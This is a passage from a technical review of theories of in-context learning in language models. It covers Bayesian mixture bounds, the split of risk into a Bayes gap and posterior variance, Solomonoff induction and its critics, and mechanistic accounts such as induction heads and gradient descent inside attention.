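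In-context learning disappeared without a mixture of concepts in the training data. A transformer trained on a single concept did no better with more examples in the prompt. Neither did one trained on random transitions, although it had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. A transformer trained on the original five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones. All three results fit the mixture account. The last fits because there is no special reason to expect a mixture to predict well on sources it doesn't contain.

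Other results are harder to fit to this view. On the version with 50 different tokens, an LSTM and a 12-layer transformer reached almost the same loss on held-out documents (1.35 and 1.33), yet the LSTM answered 96 per cent of prompts correctly and the transformer 81 per cent. Two networks can therefore be about equally close to the mixture on documents and still behave quite differently on prompts, because the training loss does little to constrain a network on such unusual sequences. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. They also report that larger transformers do better on prompts at equal loss, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the margins of error for the 12-layer and 16-layer networks overlap.

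Reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the limit of many examples. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and it recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues think the prompt's unfamiliar format lowers accuracy at first. GPT-3 shows both effects too.

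### Splitting the error in two

Xie and colleagues assumed that the model matches the mixture exactly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, instead ask how large the mismatch is. In their setting, a prompt is a list of inputs with numerical outputs. A random draw first selects a family of functions, such as straight lines, and then one function from that family. Each output is the function's value plus noise. The model must predict the function's value at a new input, and its risk is the average squared error.

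For squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean, and the risk splits exactly into two parts:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the examples, and no network can remove it. If the examples leave the values 2 and 4 equally likely, the posterior mean is 3 and the variance is 1. A network that predicts 3.5 then has an expected squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from missing the mean and 1 from the variance. In the log-loss argument, the KL divergence between the mixture and the network corresponds to the Bayes gap.

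Wakayama and Suzuki prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the expected Bayes gap after training is at most of the order of

m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here N is the number of training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, m is the number of features the network computes, d is the number of input variables plus one, and s, at most 1, measures how smoothly the best prediction varies with the prompt. A larger m lets the network approximate the posterior mean more closely but requires more data. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink as (pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)). When s = 1, halving this part of the bound takes four times as much data for one input variable and 64 times as much for nine.

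The posterior variance depends on the prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki show that the error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example tends to be evidence against every wrong family. The remaining error is at most the worst-case error of the best method designed for the right family. The learning curves for a coin with a short list of biases and a coin with an unknown bias differ in the same way. If the families are equally easy to tell apart, the number of examples needed to identify the right one grows only with the logarithm of the number of families. In an experiment with two families, about three examples were enough for a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture to come close to a Bayesian predictor that knew the family in advance.

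The identity and the result about families hold for any network, but the bound on the Bayes gap covers only transformers with uniform attention. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different parts of its context, ordinarily giving some parts more weight than others depending on what they contain. With uniform attention, it takes a plain average over all the examples. This loses nothing essential when the examples are independent and their order doesn't matter, but it would work poorly for a sentence, where word order matters. Wakayama and Suzuki could not extend the proof to ordinary attention because its weights depend on the whole prompt. Their GPT-2 experiments do use ordinary attention. A formula combining N and p, as in the theorem, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas based on N or p alone accounted for 3 per cent or less.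 Wakayama and Suzuki treat this as support for the general shape of the bound but not for its exact exponents.

They also suggest that large language models train on so much text that only the posterior variance still matters. This goes well beyond the theorem. The bound shrinks very slowly when there are many input variables, and it assumes that future prompts come from the training distribution. If the input distribution shifts, the Bayes gap can grow, and they bound this growth in proportion to the size of the shift.

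Jeon, Lee, Lei and Van Roy had divided the error differently in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes their two parts as meta-learning error, from learning what the tasks have in common, and intra-task error, from learning the task at hand. Even the Bayes-optimal predictor makes both errors. They therefore reflect how much an ideal learner still has to learn, whereas the Bayes gap measures how far a real network is from that ideal.

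When the data come from a mixture of N transformers, Jeon and colleagues bound the in-context error by log(N)/τ, where τ is the context length. This has the same form as the per-symbol mixture bound for N equally weighted sources.

### Web text as a mixture

The researchers chose the sources in each of these studies, but nobody chose the sources of web text. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even defining a "task" is hard for text on that scale, so it is hard to say which prompts the training distribution covers.

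The mixture bound does not require an official list of sources, because it holds for every way of dividing the text into sources. Suppose that recipes make up one in a thousand documents and recipes for vegan soup one in a million. On a new soup recipe, an optimal network's total loss is at most about 10 bits higher than that of the best predictor of recipes in general, and at most about 20 bits higher than that of the best predictor of vegan soup recipes. The second limit is more useful if the vegan soup predictor's loss over the whole document is more than 10 bits lower than the general recipe predictor's. If the entire web is treated as a single source with a weight of one, the bound shows only that the network predicts as well as itself, which does not explain in-context learning.

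So the explanation depends on the training data containing, for most prompts, a source that predicts the prompt well and makes up a reasonable share of the data. Genewein and colleagues think that very broad training data may make apparently new tasks familiar in this sense. They also allow that the prompts may really be outside the training distribution, and that the architecture's own biases may make the network generalise well. They regard the choice between these explanations as an open question. If the second is correct, the theorem would leave much of the success of language models unexplained.

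Genewein and colleagues draw most of their evidence from their own group's work, in which small networks closely match exact Bayesian predictors on known sources. They acknowledge that large language models have failed a test of consistency with Bayesian updating, but reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which real models don't reach. This defends the theorem, but it means such failures can count only against the claim that a particular model is close to the minimum. To test that claim on web text, researchers would need a practical limit on the approximation gap, and Genewein and colleagues list finding one as an open problem.

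## The view that language models approximate Solomonoff induction

The mixture argument applies only to sequences from sources in the training data. Solomonoff induction is a mixture over all computable sources, so if pretraining brings a language model close to it, the model should also adapt quickly to sequences from computable sources outside the training data.

### A prior over programs

The definitions rely on a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of time or memory. Programs are strings of bits, and the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a short loop prints them. For almost every string of a million coin flips, the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself.

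Now suppose that the machine reads fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum is over the programs p that make the machine print x, excluding any that extend another program in the sum, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. As in any mixture, the forecast for the next symbol a is M(xa)/M(x). Updating removes the programs whose output conflicts with the sequence so far and rescales the weights of the rest.

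A program can use later coin flips as a source of randomness, so the mixture includes random sources as well as fixed sequences. A source μ has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The mixture bound then limits the regret against μ to about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 nats. The squared error of the forecasts, summed over all steps, has an expected value no larger than this:

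expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states Solomonoff's bound in this form. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693. By the same arithmetic as for the three coins, fewer than 34,700 forecasts are expected to be off by more than 0.1, even in an infinite sequence. The count is much lower if the program produces the sequence with certainty. The mixture then loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen only about 1,000 times.

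Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, so M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Dividing them by their sum corrects this.

### The case for the view

An optimal network takes its prior from its training data, so training it on the output of random programs would give it the universal prior. Web text records a great variety of processes, including computer code, arithmetic and games, although it was not generated by random programs. Supporters of the view hold that as data become more diverse, the most efficient way to predict them is to learn general rules for finding patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the in-context abilities of language models could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

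Supporters also cite properties of the networks themselves. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a proof that a wide network of a basic kind, given random weights, is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. A random search for weights that fit the data will therefore tend to find simple functions. They also note that transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to general-purpose computers. But a narrow network is not a short program, and they leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training.

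Diverse training data alone would not produce a prior over programs. A famous speech occurs on the web thousands of times, while the output of some very short program may never occur there. An optimal network would give the speech far more weight, although the speech takes many more bits to describe. Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage, since human text suits the tasks people care about and random programs often don't. But the learned prior would at best be universal in a loose sense, and it would heavily favour things people write.

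### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks directly to perform Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs, ran them and trained networks to predict the outputs. These training sequences would follow the universal prior exactly if there were no limits on the programs' length, running time or output. Limiting the programs gives a computable version of the prior, which approaches the original as the limits grow. In the experiments, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, used 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols.

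The programs used a tiny language with seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing the stored numbers, jumping and printing. Most random programs in such a language do nothing interesting. The team found interesting programs 137 times more often by making some instructions more likely than others.

Biased sampling of programs provably keeps the prior universal if a computer can calculate the sampling probabilities, every finite program has some chance of selection, and the probability of a particular string of instructions shrinks to zero as the string grows. The biased prior then equals the ordinary universal prior of a different universal machine. This second machine is like the first with a decoder in front that turns fair coin flips into biased instructions. In principle, then, a prior could favour programs relevant to human tasks and still include every program.

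Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and three other types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. Larger networks had lower regret. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, so the team used an upper limit on its loss. If a program of ℓ bits prints x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) and the loss on x is at most ℓ bits. The team calculated a limit of this kind from the programs that generated the sequences. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they saw only the programs' output. This shows that the networks learned a wide range of patterns, but not that they came close to Solomonoff induction, because many programs can print the same output and the true loss may be far below the limit. The team says that it cannot guarantee universality.

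They then tested the networks on sequences from 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that were not in the training data. Transformers transferred best to these tasks, but the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to Markov sources, in which only recent symbols affect the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues add that training data, even if drawn from the universal prior, cannot fully explain success on new sequences, and that the biases of the architecture and the training algorithm must also contribute.

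### A proof about existing language models

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that existing language models approximate Solomonoff induction. For any text x, the paper constructs a program from the trained model, the arithmetic code for x under that model, the number of tokens to decode and a random seed. The program decodes x and then samples a continuation. Wan and Mei sum 2^(−program length) over all seeds and call the total M̄(x).

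These programs are only some of the ones that print x, so M̄(x) is at most M(x). A model with lower log loss has a shorter code for x, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x). This is the first theorem. The second concerns the next token. For a long context of t tokens, M̄'s forecast for a token is approximately

t²/(4(t+1)²) × the model's probability for that token.

The factor in front is the same for every token, so it disappears when the forecasts are rescaled to add up to one. (The 4 comes from allowing two extra bits per token for the arithmetic code, although a constant number is enough for the whole text.)

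The second theorem therefore shows that M̄ predicts as the language model does, as expected, since Wan and Mei built M̄ from the model. The important step is from M̄ to M, where they write an approximation sign without bounding the error. M̄(x) is below M(x) for every text x, but this barely constrains the forecasts of M̄. The same construction would work for a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability and so never learns anything. Its M̄ would also give each symbol probability one half, and by the same reasoning this predictor would approximate Solomonoff induction.

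Wan and Mei also build the trained weights into the reference machine, so that the programs need not include them. Otherwise, every program would be longer by the size of the weights, which for GPT-3 is 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. The theory permits any universal machine, but one that already contains the model is biased towards the model's predictions.

This view explains in-context learning with Solomonoff's bound, which implies that the forecasts of his universal predictor, M, converge to those of any computable source generating the data. Extending the bound to a language model requires showing that the model gives enough probability to whatever each computable source produces, which the proof offered for this view does not do.

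The theory also led to a method for choosing few-shot examples that picks those where the model gives the right answer a low probability. In tests on spam detection, emotion recognition and news categories, this worked better than picking examples that the model predicted confidently. The result may be useful, but it isn't specific to Solomonoff induction, because any Bayesian mixture changes its weights very little after an example that it predicted with near certainty.

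### Does next-token loss reward simplicity?

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect in-context learning to simplicity in a different way, through a compression method called prequential coding. The method fits a model to the first item of a dataset, uses it to encode the second, refits it to both, uses it to encode the third, and so on. The total code length is the sum of the model's log losses on each item, computed before the model is fitted to that item.

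We can regard a language model as a learning algorithm that fits a temporary model to the tokens so far in its context and stores it in the network's activations. Its total next-token loss on a sequence then equals a prequential code length. The shortest description of a large dataset consists of a description of the distribution behind it plus a code for the data under that distribution. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a learner with a short prequential code must come close to this shortest description, so the temporary models it fits will tend to be accurate and simple.

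The equality between loss and code length is exact, but the conclusion about simplicity also depends on the complexity of the learner. A decoder needs the learner as well as the code, so the dataset's complexity is at most the code length plus the learner's complexity. A learner that already contained the dataset would achieve a very short code without finding any simple pattern. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore train on many datasets, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising one. Training this way doesn't measure the learner's complexity, which may be enormous for a large language model.

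The patterns that next-token loss favors are also "simple" only in a restricted sense. Because an optimal network's prior comes from its training data, these patterns have short descriptions in a code suited to those data, but they need not be generated by short programs.

The experiments support the more modest claim. Elmoznino and colleagues trained some transformers to predict new examples and others to predict examples already in the context. Both used the same architecture, which compressed the context so that the network couldn't look up the answer. On three kinds of task, the networks trained to predict new examples made smaller errors when the context was short, and the gap closed as the context grew. With 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic curve, the networks trained to predict examples already in the context fitted needless high-degree terms, while the others stayed closer to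 the true curve.

Their test of GPT-4 is evidence against the view that language models closely approximate Solomonoff induction. In a task based on the game Mastermind, the model had to infer a hidden code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6, from random guesses and their scores. Even with a description of the task, GPT-4 predicted the scores worse than small transformers trained on such games, and worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of earlier scores. There are about 1.7 million possible codes, so a Bayesian mixture that knew the rules would lose at most 21 bits over the entire game. The rules fit into a short program, so Solomonoff induction should also learn the task quickly. GPT-4's broad training was not enough for it to do well here, though one task and one model from 2023 can't settle the matter for current models.

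### No free lunch

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is only an ideal, but argue that any explanation of general-purpose learning needs something like it. They begin with a counting argument. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. For each of the 19 possible outputs at 0, about 15 quintillion functions fit these observations. Without a prior preference among functions, the data give no reason to favour any output, including 0, which most people would guess.

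The first such preference cannot come from past experience. If we treat each earlier problem as an observation, then by the same count every possible next problem fits equally many continuations. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a population of creatures that each compute a random function and die if they get an answer wrong. If all functions are equally common at the start, the survivors of three tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Pretraining is also learning from earlier problems, so by this argument a language model can succeed on new ones only if it had a suitable bias before it saw any data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards short programs.

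### Which machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One universal machine can run another's programs if an interpreter precedes them, so changing machines alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. This constant becomes negligible as a sequence grows to infinity, but it can matter a great deal in a prompt. If a 1,000-bit interpreter raises the regret bound from 50 bits to 1,050, the bound is useless for a prompt on which even random guessing would lose fewer than 1,000 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of machine can produce any distribution.

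They reply by including the observer's information in the definition. Their machine has an extra tape that holds everything the observer can access, such as a snapshot of the web, and programs can look things up on it. The text of *Hamlet* then has a short description because a program can point to a copy on the tape. If the observer has a better programming language, the tape contains its interpreter, and a program needs only a short pointer to use it.

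Let q be the contents of the tape, p the code of a rival predictor and x the sequence. They prove that

regret against the rival ≤ I(p : x given q) + a constant.

Here I is the number of bits by which Solomonoff induction's loss on x would fall if its tape held p as well as q. A rival can therefore do much better than Solomonoff induction only if the rival's code contains information about x that the tape lacks. This improves on a bound based on the rival's length, because a million random bits would lengthen the rival's code without helping it predict x.

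The result is a good reason not to worry about which machine is used to define the ideal, but it is little evidence of how close a language model comes to that ideal. If the tape holds a trained model's weights, Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to predict almost as well as the model or better, but the model is not guaranteed to predict almost as well as Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that current systems approximate the ideal as preliminary.

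### Doubts about simplicity and about the ideal

Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. One can construct the same universal priors as mixtures with any computable set of positive weights, without mentioning program length. The theorem on biased sampling by Grau-Moya and colleagues resembles a result Sterkenburg published in 2017, and it also supports his doubt. Universal priors succeed in the long run because they give every computable source some weight, and a preference for simplicity adds nothing to that guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues largely agree, since any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. They replace simplicity with accessibility, meaning how short a description is from the observer's position. Over a short context, however, the size of each weight matters as much as whether it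 is positive, and the long-run guarantee does not determine how to choose the weights.

Sterkenburg also thinks it may be empty to say that a system approximates Solomonoff induction. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. Any computable approximation also loses the guarantee of success on all computable sources, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. The advice to approximate it then amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg recommends studying which biases a network has and which data they suit.

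Ebtekar and colleagues still find the ideal useful as a baseline that shows where real systems fall short, and as a target for systems with far more computing power than their rivals. These uses are compatible with Sterkenburg's criticism if researchers choose the machine and the limits before they look at the predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues did this for small networks, and their claims could have turned out false. Wan and Mei adapted the machine to the model, so their result is open to Sterkenburg's criticism.

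### Putnam's argument and complex predictors

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, one can construct a sequence that it fails to learn by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without limit. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem only because it is not computable. Sterkenburg shows that versions of the argument still apply when one allows predictors that a computer can only approximate in the limit.

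A language model is a computer program, so there are sequences it can never learn. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that adding the program for such a sequence to a mixture only creates a new mixture that fails on another sequence, and that doing this systematically makes the computation far slower. They therefore treat Solomonoff induction as the limit of what a learner could do with unlimited computing power. A generator that consults the model at every step is also unlikely to have produced an ordinary document. This argument is a reasonable defence of a language model's practical abilities, but it gives up the claim that the model is universal. How well the model adapts then depends on which sources it can learn, which only tests can show.

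Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, strengthened the objection by measuring the complexity of the sequences that a predictor fails to learn. Putnam's construction adds only a few instructions to the predictor, so every computable predictor fails on some sequence that is at most about as complex as the predictor itself. A predictor that can eventually learn all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also describes a predictor only slightly more complex than this, which runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one whose output agrees with the data. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences, such as endless repetitions of a long random string, but none can learn all of them, so no short algorithm can come near the generality of Solomonoff induction.

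This limit is less of a problem for in-context learning than for a hand-designed learning algorithm. The pretraining algorithm is short, but the predictor it produces contains billions of weights, which get most of their complexity from the training text. Legg's theorem therefore restricts the pretraining algorithm, as a predictor, much more than the trained network. This may partly explain why a network can learn more effectively from its context than the simple algorithm that trained it learns from text. But complexity, though necessary for general prediction, is far from sufficient, since a network with random weights is also complex. Legg's theorem also concerns eventual success with unlimited data and computing time, so it cannot explain why a language model needs only a few dozen symbols to pick up a pattern.

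## The view that the theory leaves the learning unexplained

The mixture bound holds however a predictor arrives at its forecasts, which sceptics see as a weakness. They argue that even if a network satisfies the bound, we still don't know what it computes from its context or why training made it do so. Some also doubt that we learn anything about a network by calling it Bayesian.

### Is every language model Bayesian?

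Let Q be the distribution that a language model assigns to whole sequences. After the context x, the model gives the next token a the probability Q(xa)/Q(x), by the definition of conditional probability. So every such model conditions on its context, whether its forecasts are good or bad.

Every such model is also a Bayesian mixture. Take all possible sequences of 100 tokens, treat each one as a source that always produces that sequence, and give it a prior weight equal to its probability under Q. Updating this mixture by Bayes' theorem reproduces the model's forecasts exactly. By the mixture bound, the model's loss on x is at most log(1/Q(x)), but this is already its loss on x by definition.

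For example, a predictor can commit the gambler's fallacy and still be Bayesian in the loose sense. Suppose it gives heads and tails equal probability on the first flip, and afterwards gives 0.8 to whichever side did not come up last. On a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, it loses about 1.68 bits per flip and never improves, while a predictor that always gives both sides equal probability loses 1 bit per flip.

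Some researchers connect in-context learning to Bayesian inference in very general terms. Ye, Yang and colleagues, in *Pre-training and In-context Learning IS Bayesian Inference a la De Finetti*, claim an "explicit" equivalence between the two. They follow the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who based Bayesian inference on forecasts of observable events instead of priors over hidden parameters. On this view, pretraining is a form of empirical Bayes, which means estimating a prior from data. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) adds that generating further data from the model amounts to sampling from a posterior.

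This equivalence avoids the charge of being empty only because it assumes that sequences are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the items doesn't change the probability. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sources that each draw their items independently. A list of worked examples may be roughly exchangeable, but the words of a paragraph are not, and a transformer's predictions may depend on the order of its examples.

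Choosing the prior after seeing the results also weakens the claim. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) applies Bayes' theorem repeatedly to derive a formula for how predictions improve with more examples. For M candidate distributions, the formula has M² + M numbers to fit, so five distributions need 30. A good fit shows that Bayesian updating could have produced the curve. Predicting the curve from a prior fixed beforehand would be much stronger evidence.

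### Claims that can fail

Defenders of the theory can answer by naming the sources and the prior before they look at the network's forecasts. Suppose they claim that a network predicts like some mixture of coins. If θ is a coin's probability of heads, the mixture's probability of heads is the average of θ, and its probability of two heads in a row is the average of θ². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so a mixture of coins never lowers its forecast for heads after seeing heads. The gambler's-fallacy predictor does lower it, so it can't be predicting like any mixture of coins.

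Once someone has named the sources and the prior, several tests follow:

- If researchers can compute the exact mixture, the network's forecasts should match it.
- The network's excess loss should fall at the rate for that class of sources, such as k/(2n) nats for k unknown parameters.
- The forecasts should satisfy any identity that holds for every mixture in the class. For exchangeable sequences, one such identity is the martingale property, which says that a model's forecast does not change on average when it first adds an item sampled from that forecast.
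- On sequences from outside the class, the network should do badly in the same way as the mixture, and by the same amount.

Large language models failed the martingale test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024).

*Learning Source Structure* tried the test on sequences from outside the class. Each token in its training sequences was one of 64 labels, and each label stood for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers followed independent Markov chains, and the table linking pairs to labels never changed. In the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels without telling the network. A Bayesian predictor that trusts the old table can only fit two independent chains, so part of its error remains however long the sequence is. This remaining error is

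H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where U and V are the two numbers as the old table reads them, U′ and V′ are the next two, and H is the conditional entropy of what precedes the bar, given what follows it. For one type of source the formula gave 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor was at 2.299 bits and the transformer at 2.309.

The transformer's poor performance on the shuffled source is good evidence here. The source is still an ordinary Markov chain, so a predictor that only counted which label follows which would eventually learn it. A network with a general ability to find patterns might have learned it too.

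Feder and Urbanke also replaced one or both chains partway through a sequence. The Bayesian account predicts that replacing both adds twice as much loss as replacing one, or 0.345 bits, and the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. This test is less demanding because, as they point out, any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. All of their sources were synthetic, and their largest network had 26 million weights.

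Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, found a case where the named mixture does not determine a prediction. When every source in a mixture gives a prompt a probability of zero, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the posterior is undefined. In small-scale experiments, transformers still generalised to such prompts by combining familiar parts in new ways. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this. The theorem does not constrain forecasts on such sequences, so it leaves the transformers' success on them unexplained.

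### How an induction head copies

Even an accurate Bayesian description of a network's forecasts does not explain how the network produces them. To find out, researchers study its attention heads, which move information between positions in the context. At each position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values at those positions.

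An induction head uses this mechanism to copy. Suppose each word is one token, and a story contains "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again.

1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity. The position of "Quill" now carries a record that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions with a record of "Ada".
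3. The key at "Quill" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
4. The value there identifies the token "Quill", and the head raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The procedure works even if the name never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improves sharply when these heads form during training, and that disabling the heads in small models removes much of that learning.

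A statistical version handles sources that are partly random. Suppose the alphabet is A, B and C, the current token is A, and earlier in the context A was followed by B three times and by C once. A head that attends equally to the four positions that follow an A gets the observed frequencies of 0 for A, 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. Adding one to each count before dividing changes these to 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

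Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained on random Markov chains of this kind. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes the resulting components as statistical induction heads that compute posterior probabilities from counts of neighbouring pairs. Adding one to each count gives the Bayesian mixture's forecast under a uniform prior, as it did for the coin of unknown bias. *Learning Source Structure* proposes that attention finds the relevant tokens and accumulates the counts. On this account, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, learn how to turn the counts into a forecast, and the prior affects only this step.

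### Gradient descent inside attention

Other research studies prompts that list inputs x with numerical outputs y. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to fit a slope w so that y = wx. Gradient descent starts at w = 0. At each step it multiplies each example's error by its input, adds up the results and moves w by a fixed fraction of the total. If the fraction is 0.1, the first step moves w by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. The next two steps take w to 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the exact answer of 2.

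After the first step, the prediction for a new input x is

0.1 × (2 × (1·x) + 4 × (2·x)).

An attention head can compute this directly. The new input serves as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example outputs as values. The head weights each value by how well its key matches the query, then adds up the results. This is linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes the weights add up to one. More layers can carry out more steps.

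*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the main results. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on such tasks approximate gradient descent and can learn more advanced procedures that also correct for curvature. Ahn and colleagues proved that an optimal transformer in their setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before using it. Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers can also imitate ridge regression, which adds a penalty λw² to the squared error. In the example, the penalty changes the slope from 10/5 to 10/(5 + λ), which is about 1.67 when λ = 1.

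Ridge regression is also a Bayesian method. If the slopes and the noise in the outputs both come from bell curves centred on zero, the posterior mean of the slope is the ridge answer, with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the slope variance. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithms in their transformers approached Bayesian estimators as the networks got larger.

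Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of context in a more general way. Suppose attention passes a vector a to the next layer when there is no context, and a + d when there is. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, then

W(a + d) = (W + Wd·aᵀ/|a|²) a,

because aᵀa/|a|² equals one. The context therefore has the same effect as a small change to the weights, even though the stored weights stay the same. However, this identity holds for every d, including one that makes the predictions worse. It is open to the same objection as the loose use of "Bayesian", since it describes any effect of context as an update without showing that the update is a good one.

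### What the circuits leave out

Sceptics conclude that these circuits, not the regret bound, cause the improvement. They are right about causes inside the network, where an induction head raises the probability of "Quill". Defenders reply that the circuit explains how the network produces its forecasts, while the optimum explains which forecasts training rewards.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) combines the two. In its theory, feed-forward layers determine which statistic of the context to measure next, attention averages that statistic over the context, and the network stores the results in compressed form. This suits examples whose order doesn't matter, but the theory leaves out ordinary attention, which lets a head retrieve a particular earlier token.

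The reply is more convincing if the optimum predicts something about the circuits, and *Learning Source Structure* gives two examples. The first is about when copying should help. In a family of Markov sources, depth controls how much the next token depends on the current one. At depth zero the order of the tokens carries no information, so looking for repeated pairs only adds errors. Feder and Urbanke compared a normal transformer with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn how common each token was but not what tended to follow it. At depth zero, the normal transformer did worse than the shuffled one, as the Bayesian calculation predicted. At depth three, after 64 tokens, it saved 0.263 bits per token, compared with a Bayesian prediction of 0.262, although both figures have a standard error of nearly 0.03.

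The other case is a token that appears for the first time, when an induction head has nothing to copy. A Bayesian predictor can still use what followed other tokens if some continuations tend to be likely after every token in the sequence. Eight-layer transformers trained on sources with this shared tendency came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Transformers trained on sources without it correctly ignored the other tokens and gave every continuation nearly the same probability. The Bayesian account predicted both behaviours, which could not have been predicted from a description of induction heads alone.

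### A test with correlated noise

In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) look for a task on which gradient descent and Bayesian prediction give different predictions. They compare transformers with selective state-space models, such as Mamba. These models read one item at a time and keep a running summary of the past, and the inputs determine how the summary changes.

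In their task, a hidden quantity z drifts over time, and each observation x is z plus noise:

zₜ = 0.9zₜ₋₁ + wₜ, xₜ = zₜ + vₜ, vₜ = αvₜ₋₁ + √(1 − α²) εₜ.

Here w and ε are fresh random shocks, and α is between 0.9 and 1, so most of the noise carries over from one observation to the next. A Bayesian predictor tracks both z and the noise. Zhang and Xing prove that, for a long context of k observations, its excess squared error is at most c₁/k, while the excess for a predictor that fits the context as if the noise were independent at each step is at least c₂/k. The ratio c₂/c₁ grows without limit as α approaches 1. They count transformers that perform gradient descent among the predictors that assume independent noise, and conclude that state-space models have an advantage.

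The conclusion depends on a very weak version of gradient descent. Zhang and Xing's predictor chooses the single number y that minimises

Σ(y − xᵢ)² + λy²,

so it merely averages the observations and shrinks the result towards zero. Since x fluctuates around zero, the average of a long context is close to zero and hardly helps. When the shocks have variance one and α is 0.95, this predictor's squared error is about 6.3, while multiplying the latest observation by 0.91 gives an error of about 1.1. Gradient descent can find the factor 0.91 by fitting each observation to the one before it. A transformer that copies each observation to the next position, as the early head of an induction circuit does, has the pairs it needs for this.

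The averaging predictor fails mainly because it ignores the order of the data. When the noise is independent instead of correlated, the average still has an error of about 6.3, while the best multiple of the latest observation has an error of about 2.7.

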